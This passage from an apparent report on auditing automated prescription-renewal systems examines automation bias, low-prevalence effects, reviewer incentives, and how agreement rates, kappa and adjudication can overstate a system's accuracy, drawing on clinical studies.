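The obvious remedy for outcome bias is to hide the outcome, since Fischhoff's second experiment suggests that asking reviewers to ignore it is not enough. A service could give them a copy of the record that ends at the renewal, and mix cases that led to injury with uneventful ones so that a case's selection for review doesn't reveal its outcome. Hiding the outcome makes the verdicts fairer, but reviewers will still miss the same information the automated system missed. It can also hide a clue to that information, such as a later hospital note that mentions an older test result. Reviewers could therefore record one verdict before seeing the later notes and another afterwards, with a reason for any change.

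Giving reviewers the patient's full chart addresses the blind spot more directly. *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (2026) describes a user with possible bronchitis who had a history of blood clots and was taking a combined contraceptive pill, which can cause clots. The AI mentioned both facts, but clinicians in the study faulted it for not highlighting the danger of the combination. Without the health record, they would have had no reason to object.

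Even a small sample of full-chart reviews could show how much the ordinary review misses. Suppose physicians judge 1,000 randomly chosen renewals from the system's record alone and find 12 errors, then open the charts and find eight more. The ordinary review caught 12 of the 20 known errors, so its detection rate is at most 60%. That figure is imprecise because it rests on so few errors, and it may not hold for a different mix of drugs.

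Charts have gaps too. A patient without a regular doctor may have few records, and a test from another hospital may never reach the chart. Sometimes the conversation is more accurate than the chart. Brodeur and colleagues excluded two patients when it emerged during the chat that they wanted to discuss something other than the reason for the visit on their charts. For the other patients, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's output settled the final diagnosis from the chart eight weeks after the visit, using later tests and specialists' notes. Even then, 52 of the 98 diagnoses were not supported by a diagnostic test.

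A service can also telephone a random sample of patients a few weeks after their renewals. The calls could uncover side effects that patients had told only their own doctors about, and medicines they forgot to mention to the chatbot. Patients who are in hospital or have died won't answer, so the service also needs to follow up the people it can't reach instead of assuming they are well. A call wouldn't have helped the man taking lisinopril while he still felt well and didn't know his test result.

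Checking the recorded history against a fresh interview tests the chatbot's questions more directly. A pharmacist who hasn't read the transcript could call the patient within a day or two and ask them to read out the labels on every medicine in the house. *Uncovering Students' Inquiry Patterns in GenAI-Supported Clinical Practice* (2025) reports that pharmacists already learn to check such interviews against doctors' records and dispensing histories, and that pharmacy students often miss medicines or record wrong doses. In a survey of 136 Egyptian pharmacists and physicians, *Medication reconciliation in clinical practice* found that about 60% used medicine boxes from home as a source and 72% interviewed both the patient and a relative or carer.

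The second interview isn't necessarily right. The chatbot's questions may have helped the patient remember more, or the patient may have started a new drug between interviews. If the two histories differ, someone has to check the bottles, the pharmacy or the chart to learn which is correct. Even matching histories can be wrong, because the patient may have made the same mistake twice.

All of these checks require a reliable record of the information the system had when it made the decision. Public Citizen (2026) urged Utah to support preserving the information behind each AI recommendation, the recommendation itself and the clinician's response. If a company keeps only the chatbot's summary, a pharmacist who discovers an unlisted drug can't tell whether the chatbot failed to ask about it, the patient didn't mention it, or the patient mentioned it and the chatbot left it out of the summary.

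## How reviewers judge when the machine's answer is in front of them

A reviewer can miss an error even when all the evidence is on the screen. Suppose a woman asks to renew apixaban, a blood thinner, and mentions during the chat that she has started taking aspirin for her back. The system's summary lists the aspirin but ends with "no significant interactions, renewal approved". A physician deciding the case alone would probably stop to consider the aspirin, but one who reads the summary after the approval may pass over it because the question already seems settled.

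This is automation bias, and it lowers the detection rate among the errors that a reviewer could have seen.

### How automation bias works

One part of the bias is anchoring. People who start from a given answer tend to adjust it too little, so the physician notices the aspirin but decides that a low dose is probably fine. Another part is that people stop looking for contrary evidence sooner, so the physician never reads the line about aspirin. More time per case might help a physician who stops reading too early, but it would do less for one who has read everything and is explaining the problem away.

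Researchers usually sort the resulting mistakes into commission errors and omission errors. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) defines a commission error as a clinician following wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. A pilot makes the same kind of error by shutting down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning while the other instruments read normal. In an omission error, the clinician fails to act because the machine gave no prompt, as when a pilot doesn't notice a wrong altitude because no alarm sounded.

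A physician who accepts the apixaban renewal despite the aspirin makes a commission error. If the patient's chart was also open and showed failing kidneys, but the physician didn't look because the system hadn't flagged them, that is an omission error. The physician accepts the renewal in both cases, so the review's results don't show which error occurred, or whether there was an error at all.

Much of the early research on automation bias concerned aviation. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed it together with work on complacency, which is poor monitoring of a machine by someone who has other tasks to do. They found both problems in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not cure complacency, and training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. They concluded that attention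 plays a central part in both problems. A physician who reviews renewals between appointments also has other tasks to do, and so works in the conditions that produce complacency.

A physician who accepts a wrong answer from the machine might have made the same mistake alone, so accepting it is not always automation bias. To tell the difference, an experiment has to compare judgements of the same cases with and without the machine's answer, and several of the best-known experiments don't make this comparison.

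### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and grade each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were right for all ten training images, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

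| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference unless the suggestions were wrong, and even then the most experienced group misread more than half of the images. A company that watched its reviewers handle only correct decisions could not tell which of them would notice an incorrect one.

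The gap of up to 60 points overstates how much the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy. Every image came with a suggestion, so the experiment did not measure how well the radiologists read unaided. Part of the gap may have come from right suggestions raising accuracy, and the 12 images may have been harder to begin with. Sánchez concludes more generally that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, which do not establish how large or lasting the effect is.

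The finding is probably not limited to mammography, since similar results have appeared in other specialties. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), a review for sonographers, describes an experiment in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect advice even after the researchers told them the system was unreliable. In pathology, an AI assistant improved readers' overall performance but misled them on hard cases when its suggestions were wrong.

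### Physicians and language models

A mammogram suggestion is a single category, but a language model also gives a fluent argument for its answer. Newer trials have tested whether physicians can resist that argument when it is wrong.

For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. Half the physicians had access to the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in, giving credit for the diagnoses considered, the evidence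 for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

Physicians given sound advice averaged 84.9% for reasoning and those given flawed advice 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. For the leading diagnosis alone, they scored 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted difference of about 18 points. Three of the cases were the same in both groups, so the difference probably came mostly from the other three. If the groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, flawed advice lowered the reasoning score by an average of about 28 points on the altered ones.

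NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation may have been larger than the overall result. Because the comparison group had good AI advice rather than none, the trial shows that flawed advice is worse than sound advice, but not whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

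A simulation by Biro and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, comes closer to a reviewer's work because the physicians were checking a finished product. Twenty primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained a serious error. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelled a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

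In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI-drafted responses, four of which contained errors. On average, they missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts, and at least 13 physicians missed each error. Only one physician corrected all four, and only five noticed the problem with a child's symptoms. Yet 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

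Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent a flawed draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least one physician in five must have edited the reply without fixing the error. So an edit doesn't prove that the reviewer checked the medical content. A renewal service that counted reviewers' comments as a sign of careful reading could be misled in the same way.

The simulation was small and had no comparison group of physicians writing replies from scratch, some of whom might also have missed the blood clot. But measuring how many of these errors get past a physician's check doesn't require that group, and in the simulation most of the errors got past, whatever the cause.

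### Evidence of a smaller effect

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) did include the missing comparison. In this trial, 13 Spanish family physicians conducted 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation, but chance determined whether the physician could see its suggestions. The researchers could therefore count how often physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis as the assistant without having seen its suggestions.

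When the assistant's suggestion was wrong, physicians gave the same answer 38.8% of the time if they couldn't see it and 55.8% of the time if they could. That is about 17 more agreements per 100 such consultations. The difference could have been chance, because there were so few of these consultations that the data are compatible with anything from a slight reduction in agreement to a large increase.

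Given that result, much of the agreement with wrong answers in the other trials may come from cases that mislead both people and machines. Hiding the machine's answer from reviewers would not remove that part of the agreement. The cases were deliberately difficult, which probably raised the number of shared mistakes, and routine renewals may produce fewer.

The assistant also helped overall. Physicians who could see it included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% for those who couldn't. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant, and the unassisted physicians were not allowed to look anything up, so the benefit in ordinary practice may be smaller.

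Physicians sometimes make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%.

The largest test in real clinics also found no sign that specialists copied the machine's answers. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients and writes a report for their specialist with a likely diagnosis and suggested tests. The trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. A program trained to tell the specialists' notes on PreA patients from their notes on patients who hadn't used it did little better than chance. The researchers also found no significant differences between the two sets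 of notes in the recorded histories, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatments. Tao and colleagues call this "compelling evidence" against direct adoption of the chatbot's content.

The comparison of notes is good evidence that PreA did not change how specialists generally wrote or practised, but weaker evidence about whether they copied its errors. A specialist who copies a correct diagnosis writes the same note as one who works it out, so copying would be visible mainly where the chatbot was wrong. If it was wrong in only a few cases in a hundred, a comparison of all the notes could easily miss the copying. The trial included no deliberate errors that would have made copying easier to see.

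The same trial shows how high agreement can be without any copying. PreA's reports matched the specialists' notes on the diagnosis in 66.7% of cases and disagreed in fewer than 6%. In the rest, the specialist had written nothing to compare. When those cases are excluded, the reports and notes agreed more than 90% of the time. The specialists had also talked to the patients themselves, so they had an independent source of information that a reviewer who reads only the chatbot's transcript lacks.

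Checking can also work well when the task is easier, as when a reviewer can compare a transcription with what someone said. *For the record* (2026), a review of software that writes clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. *For the record* adds that omissions are harder to find, because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

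### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Someone who has examined hundreds of normal cases in a row tends to stop searching the next case sooner and to want stronger evidence before calling it abnormal.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested this in a working breast screening service in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of images with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the radiologists reported recognising an added case. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 images in one session, knowing they were in a study, and missed 12%.

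Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the session, so at least those were visible. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the laboratory and the clinic differed in more than the frequency of cancer, and another difference may have made the readers more attentive in the laboratory. Still, the pattern matches simpler experiments. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate.

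The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic, 20% compared with 27%, although that difference could be due to chance. If reviewers of renewals behave similarly, they would accept more decisions, both right and wrong, when errors are rare.

The trials of AI advice therefore probably overstate how well reviewers catch errors. Wrong answers made up 30% of the main set in the mammography experiment, half the cases for the Pakistani physicians who received flawed advice, and 22% of the drafted messages. If a renewal system erred in 1% of its decisions, a reviewer would see an average of 99 correct decisions for every wrong one. Researchers have mostly studied the low-prevalence effect in visual searches, so its size may differ for reading transcripts. But Biro and colleagues suspected a similar effect even in their short exercise, where the physicians may have become less vigilant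 because most of the drafts were fine.

A more accurate system can make this worse. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (2024), people looked for target letters in images where a mock AI had drawn boxes around its guesses. As the boxes became more accurate, participants did better overall but were more likely to accept a box around the wrong letter. Participants who recognised that a model was poor searched the images thoroughly. An update that halves a renewal system's errors may therefore reduce the share of the remaining errors that reviewers notice. A detection rate measured before the update would then overstate the rate after it.

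The effect is hard to remove. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several failed attempts, including a compulsory delay before answering and an eye tracker that showed people which parts of the image they hadn't examined. Studies with two searchers gave mixed results. The failure of the compulsory delay suggests that regulators may not fix the problem by setting a minimum time for each review.

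Adding extra targets with feedback did help in a study by Becker and colleagues. Students searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of the displays. The researchers scattered 50 extra displays through the task, each containing a T, and told the students afterwards where it was. The students then found more of the other Ts. When the target could be either a T or an O, however, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it had appeared in the extra displays. Planting wrong doses in a renewal review might similarly help physicians spot other wrong doses but not drug interactions.

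### Speed, volume and the reviewer's employer

Reviewers who have little time can't search for contrary evidence even if they want to. Suppose a service renews 10,000 prescriptions a month and physicians review 5% of them. The 500 reviews take about 42 hours at five minutes each, but only about eight hours at one minute each. A company that pays for the reviews saves most of the cost by encouraging speed, and the agreement rate doesn't show how long the reviewers spent.

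The best-known example of extremely fast review comes from health insurance. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software checked the tests and treatments on each claim against those Cigna accepted for the diagnosis, and the doctors signed the resulting denials in batches. Reviewing 300,000 claims takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, and would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each.

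Cigna disputed the report, saying the software was meant to speed up payment for routine services. It also pointed out that patients had already received the treatment before the review. In July 2023, patients filed a proposed class action in federal court in California. In March 2025, the judge allowed part of the case to continue, ruling that those claims were plausible enough to pursue but not deciding whether Cigna had broken the law.

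The doctors signed after the treatment but before the denials took effect, so this was a form of pre-issuance review. It shows that requiring a doctor's approval before a denial takes effect doesn't guarantee that a doctor has considered the case. An agreement rate calculated from those signatures would have been close to 100% and would have measured only the software's output.

Review times can show that a reviewer was too fast to have read the material. A patient's conversation with PreA took about three and a half minutes, and a reviewer who accepts it after two seconds hasn't read it. Long times are weaker evidence of a careful review, because a physician may leave a case open while answering the telephone. Short times can be legitimate when the material is short. The specialists in the PreA trial spent an average of 15 seconds on the chatbot's report, but they were about to see the patient.

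The effort of objecting also affects reviewers' decisions. A reviewer can accept a finished renewal with one click. To reject it, the reviewer may have to write a reason, call the pharmacy, and find a patient who has already started the tablets. If a company pays a flat fee for each case, every objection lowers the reviewer's hourly pay. Paying by the hour would remove that incentive, though a manager could still expect a certain number of cases per shift.

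Reviewers employed by the vendor have another reason to accept the machine's answer, because a high agreement rate may help the company win permission to reduce review. None of the trials described here varied who paid the reviewers, so they can't be used to estimate how much this matters. But a physician whose name is on the prescription may object more readily for fear of a lawsuit, and one whose job depends on continued review has a personal reason to find problems. In Utah, Doctronic's own physicians questioned 9% of the renewals the system recommended, which suggests they weren't simply approving everything.

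Volume may also affect reviewers' skills over the years. Sánchez cites a study in which endoscopists, after they began using AI routinely, found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it, down from 28.4% before. The study compared two periods, so something else may have changed between them. If AI use caused the decline, physicians who mostly approve finished renewals could also become worse at deciding renewals themselves.

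### From taking advice to auditing decisions

In most of these experiments, clinicians used advice to make their own decisions. After-the-fact reviewers audit decisions that another person or a machine has already made, and they may think differently when doing so.

Anchoring should also occur in after-the-fact review, because it requires only that reviewers see the answer before forming a judgement, and a completed renewal is at least as definite an answer as a suggestion. Omission errors should also occur, since the system's record directs reviewers to the facts it used. The low-prevalence effect depends on how rare errors are, and they should be rarer in a system that is ready for automatic use than in any of the trials.

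Reviewers may rely on the machine for help less than physicians did in the advice trials. A physician who is unsure about a difficult diagnosis has good reason to lean on advice, but a reviewer checking a decision about a familiar blood pressure tablet has less need of it. The reviewer's job is also to find fault, and no patient is waiting for an answer. A clinic that gave its reviewers enough time and rewarded well-founded objections might catch a larger share of errors than the advice trials suggest.

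Other differences could make auditing less reliable. A physician diagnosing a patient knows that the answer will determine the treatment. An auditor may assume that the system, the pharmacist or the patient would already have caught a serious problem. The auditor also can't question the patient without arranging a call.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. This suggests deference will vary within a single audit. A reviewer can check a dose against a label in seconds, but may need to search another hospital's records to check a patient's kidney function. Reviewers would then defer most where errors are already hardest to find.

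There is little direct evidence on how seeing the machine's answer affects after-the-fact review. None of the trials described here asked clinicians to audit automated decisions that had already taken effect, showing the machine's answer to some and hiding it from others. The study of drafted messages comes closest because its physicians checked complete work, but they did so before the messages went out and knew that they would be the senders. Utah's published results so far also come from review before issuance.

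The existing trials therefore don't establish a detection rate for after-the-fact review, but they make it unreasonable to assume that the rate is close to 100%. Any service that measures its own rate should do so with reviewers working at their normal speed.

### Training, explanations and answering first

Training is the most popular remedy, and the evidence for it is mixed. Flawed advice still swayed the physicians in Pakistan after twenty hours of instruction. All of them had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it. Specific warnings may work better than general education. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) found that a warning reduced how much people picked up an AI's bias. But its participants were non-experts doing a simulated medical task, and the clinicians reading chest X-rays had followed wrong advice despite being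 told that the system was unreliable.

Explanations might help a reviewer see where the machine went wrong, or make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with either no advice or advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats.

| Format of the advice | Gain in accuracy over no advice | Share who followed a wrong diagnosis |
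|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a bare answer (last column), which gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases compared with 75% for the bare answer, which accounts for some of the format's advantage. That advantage was no longer significant when the researchers looked only at cases where all the formats were equally right or equally wrong.

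The clearer finding is that radiologists who saw a list of possible diagnoses followed its wrong first choice at least twice as often as those who saw a single diagnosis, perhaps because a list looks as though somebody has already considered the alternatives. The comparison is imprecise, since the model was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases in each format. But it is a reason for caution about review screens that show a renewal next to a list of risks the system has supposedly checked. Liu and colleagues likewise report that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

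A case-specific warning may be more useful to reviewers than an explanation. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a rating and a coloured traffic light based on the average judgement of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it doesn't show which helped.

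The deliberate errors may have made the traffic light look better than it would be in use. The researchers put these errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, and there was no particular reason for other models to make them too. But a system's natural errors can be common to all the models. If a blood test is missing from the record, all four models lack it, and the light may be green. A reviewer who has learned to trust the light could then search even less than before.

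The most direct way to counter anchoring is to have reviewers answer before they see the machine's answer. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2023) used this order with 50 American physicians in *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*. The physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, answered questions about risk and treatment, and then saw GPT-4's advice and could change their answers. Liu and colleagues describe a teaching method, DEFT-AI, that also requires trainees to state their own reasoning before they see an AI's recommendation.

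All of Goh's physicians answered before seeing the advice, so the study can't show whether that order produces better final decisions than seeing the advice straight away. The service can still measure agreement by comparing the physician's first answer with the system's, because the advice can't have influenced that answer, even if the physician later adopts the system's.

For renewals, this would mean showing the reviewer the patient's request and history and asking for a decision before revealing what the system did. The record would have to leave out clues such as the system's closing summary or the pharmacy's confirmation. Reviewing this way would take longer than approving a finished case, and it would not correct a history that the chatbot took badly. The physician could also still make the same mistake as the system independently, as the Spanish physicians did in nearly four out of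 ten of the cases the assistant got wrong.

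## What an agreement rate measures

A reviewer may accept a decision because it is correct, or because it is wrong and the reviewer hasn't noticed. An agreement rate adds the two kinds of acceptance together. If *e* is the system's error rate, *s* the share of wrong decisions that reviewers recognise, and *f* the share of correct decisions that they reject, the agreement rate *A* is:

*A* = (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *e*(1 − *s*)

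The first product is the share of decisions that are correct and accepted, and the second is the share that are wrong and accepted. The table applies the formula to two invented systems that each approve 10,000 renewals.

| | Safer system | More dangerous system |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, *e* | 2% | 10% |
| Detection rate, *s* | 90% | 30% |
| False objection rate, *f* | 3% | 1% |
| Correct approvals accepted | 9,506 | 8,910 |
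| Wrong approvals accepted | 20 | 700 |
| Agreement rate, *A* | 95.3% | 96.1% |

The more dangerous system makes five times as many mistakes, and its reviewers miss 35 times as many. Its agreement rate is still higher, because its reviewers object less often to both wrong and correct decisions.

*A* alone is not enough to calculate *e*, because the formula has three unknowns. An agreement rate of 96.1% could also come from a faultless system whose reviewers wrongly object to 3.9% of its decisions, or from a system that is wrong 39% of the time, if its reviewers catch one error in ten and never object to a correct decision. Someone who had measured *s* and *f* separately could solve for *e*, but published agreement rates rarely come with either measurement.

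The rate can also fall only slightly when a system gets worse. Each extra percentage point of error lowers *A* by only *s* − *f* points. If the more dangerous system doubled its error rate to 20%, its agreement rate would fall from 96.1% to 93.2%. If a reviewer objects to 4% of cases at random, without reading them, *s* and *f* are equal and the rate is 96% whatever the system's error rate.

Better reviewing lowers the agreement rate. If the more dangerous system's reviewers learned to catch 90% of its errors, agreement would drop to 90.1% even though the system hadn't changed. A company that needs a high rate to keep its permission would have a reason to prefer reviewers who catch fewer errors.

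Something similar happened in one American state in the 1980s. The organisation that reviewed hospital stays there for Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, found quality problems in 6.3% of the records it checked, so it accepted about 94%. Panels of five or ten physicians then judged a sample of the same records and estimated that 18% showed substandard care (*e*). The organisation had caught only 11% of the substandard cases (*s*) and had objected to about 5% of the others (*f*), which gives an agreement rate of 94%. The sample was only 112 records, so the true gap between the two problem rates could be much smaller or larger. Most of the missed cases never reached one of the organisation's physicians, because an initial screen had passed them.

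### Correcting for chance

If physicians would renew 97 of every 100 requests, a program that approves every request without reading it will agree with them 97% of the time. A high agreement rate therefore means little until someone compares it with the rate a system could reach without any skill.

Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, makes that comparison:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

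Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of cases in which two judges agree, and *p*ₑ is the share in which they would be expected to agree if each approved the same proportion of cases but chose them at random. Kappa is 1 when the judges always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

At the rates in Utah's May results, the system would recommend renewal in about 720 of 1,000 cases. Physicians would renew about 742, if every escalation they called overly cautious counts as a request they would have renewed. Chance alone would produce agreement in about 61% of cases, and the observed figure was about 85%, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.61. That is a respectable value, and it shows that the system did more than approve everything. But the physicians knew what the system had decided, and kappa does not correct for any influence this had on their judgments.

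Kappa is also useful only when the sample includes both renewals and escalations. When reviewers check only renewals, the system's answer is "approve" in every case, so the expected agreement equals the observed agreement and kappa is exactly zero, however good the system is. The monthly sample planned for the last phase of the Utah pilot consists of renewals, so it couldn't produce a useful kappa unless someone combined it with the escalated cases.

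A different problem arises when two physicians independently review the same approvals. In each column of the invented figures below, they agree on 960 of 1,000 cases, and each physician alone endorses the approval in 20 of the other 40.

| | Objections rare | Objections common |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 950 | 480 |
| Both object | 10 | 480 |
| Only one objects | 40 | 40 |
| Observed agreement | 96% | 96% |
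| Agreement expected by chance | 94.2% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.31 | 0.92 |

These physicians each objected to only 3% of approvals. If they had objected at random, they would have agreed 94.2% of the time. They actually agreed 96% of the time, which is 1.8 of the 5.8 points possible above chance, or a score of 0.31. Statisticians often call such a result a paradox because 96% agreement sounds excellent but 0.31 sounds poor.

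The low kappa reflects real disagreement. The first physician objected to 30 approvals, and the second shared only ten of those objections. The review is meant to find bad renewals, and although both physicians easily recognise an ordinary one, they seldom pick out the same bad ones. Publishing the full table would be better than publishing either the agreement rate or kappa alone, because it would show readers that one physician's objection has a one-in-three chance of being shared.

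Kappa is also imprecise when objections are few. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, a hospital committee twice reviewed the records of patients who had died. In nine cases it had to name the cause of a potentially preventable injury both times, and it named the same cause in 78% of them. Kappa was 0.5, with a plausible range from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). The researchers couldn't calculate kappa for another question because some cells of the table held too few cases.

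### How often physicians agree with each other

Physicians who judge care from medical records often reach different verdicts. Goldman, who reviewed the research in *JAMA* in 1992, concluded that they agreed about the quality of care only slightly more often than they would by chance. *Peer review of the quality of care* (1997), a study of the records of frail older adults, measured reliability on a scale from 0 to 1. No measure of how well clinicians had carried out the care had a reliability above 0.40, partly because individual reviewers had consistent biases.

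Hayward and Hofer (2001) asked physicians to review deaths at American veterans' hospitals and say whether better care could have prevented them. When one reviewer called a death probably or definitely preventable, the next reviewer had a 16% chance of agreeing and an 18% chance of calling it definitely not preventable.

How often reviewers agree depends on the question they are asked. The committee that reviewed hospital deaths was fairly consistent about whether treatment had injured the patient, but much less consistent about whether anyone could have prevented the injury. Renewals involve both kinds of question. Two physicians will nearly always agree on whether the dose matches the label, but they may well differ on whether a year-old blood test is recent enough. When Utah's physicians disagreed, it was mostly about requests for this kind of further information.

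Deaths and complications are harder to judge than the renewal of a stable patient's blood pressure tablets, so raw agreement on renewals should be higher than in these studies. The studies still give reason for caution about reviewers' objections, because the disputed renewals are the ones most like those harder cases.

Unreliable individual verdicts can produce a fairly stable total. In a reply to Hayward and Hofer in the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter (APSF, 2001), the writer pointed out that their reviewers had judged about 6% of deaths preventable, close to the 8% in an earlier large study. When one reviewer is too harsh and another too lenient, the errors partly cancel. Shared leniency still biases the total, though, and the writer suspected that many of the reviewers wanted, at least unconsciously, to show that things were not so bad.

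Disagreement among physicians also limits the score a system can reach. For a system that never errs, the formula reduces to *A* = 1 − *f*, where *f* is the false objection rate. Legion Health's psychiatric renewal system, for example, can draw at most nine objections in its 1,000 after-the-fact reviews if it is to pass. If its physicians wrongly object to 2% of sound renewals, a perfect system would draw about 20 objections and fail more than 99% of the time. The company could pass by hiring physicians who object less often, but they might also miss more errors.

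A system can agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other. If two physicians each depart from the right answer in 4% of cases, independently, they will agree with each other about 92% of the time, while a perfect system will agree with either of them 96% of the time. A system can therefore exceed the physicians' agreement rate by being right more often than they are. But it can also do so because the physicians read its answer first, or because the study used a generous definition of agreement.

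### A second opinion on the objections alone

Adjudication is a further review that settles a disagreement between the system and the first reviewer. In Utah, second physicians reviewed only the renewals that the first physicians had questioned, and their answers raised the published agreement rate from 91% to 97%.

The effect is easiest to see with 100 approvals. The first reviewer accepts 91 and objects to nine, and a second reviewer then accepts six of the nine, so the reported figure is 97. But the second reviewer never saw the other 91. If second reviewers had also read those, and had rejected 9% of them, the full results would look like this:

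| | Second reviewer accepts | Second reviewer objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer accepts | 83 | 8 | 91 |
| First reviewer objects | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 89 | 11 | 100 |

At least one reviewer accepts 97 of the approvals, but both accept only 83. The 9% is an assumption, since nobody has published how Utah's second physicians would have judged the accepted renewals. There is some reason to expect that they would have found problems. The committee that reviewed hospital deaths found more injuries when it read the same records again. *Health Care Quality*, a summary of American health research, describes physicians and nurses who assessed the same cases. For one complication, physicians confirmed a problem with care in up to 31% of cases where nurses had not, and for another, nurses confirmed one in up to 52% of cases where physicians had not.

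The reported figure would also rise with each extra reviewer. If a third reviewer accepted the system's decision in two-thirds of the cases still in dispute, and a fourth did the same, the 97% would become 99% and then 99.7%, with no change to the system.

This kind of adjudication does the most damage when reviewers miss many errors. Reviewers of the more dangerous system object to 390 of its 10,000 approvals, and 300 of those objections are right. Equally skilled second reviewers who make their mistakes independently would overturn about 210 of the 300 correct objections and 89 of the 90 mistaken ones. The agreement rate would rise to 99.1%, while the error rate stayed at 10%. If the second reviewers had read the accepted approvals instead, they would have found about 210 more errors.

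Some first objections are mistaken, which is a good reason for adjudication when the reviewers are careful. Reviewers of the safer system object 474 times, and 294 of those objections are wrong. Counting them all as errors would give an error rate of 4.7%, more than double the true 2%. Equally skilled second reviewers would uphold about 171 objections, which implies an error rate of 1.7%. So Utah's 97% may be closer to the truth than its 91% if the physicians rarely miss errors, but further from it if they often do.

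Statisticians had a similar argument in the 1990s about tests for chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection. New tests that detected the bacterium's DNA seemed to produce false positives when researchers compared them with the older method of growing the bacterium in a laboratory. But the older method missed many infections, so some of the apparent false positives were real cases. Researchers responded with discrepant analysis, in which they ran a third test on the samples where the first two disagreed and accepted its result.

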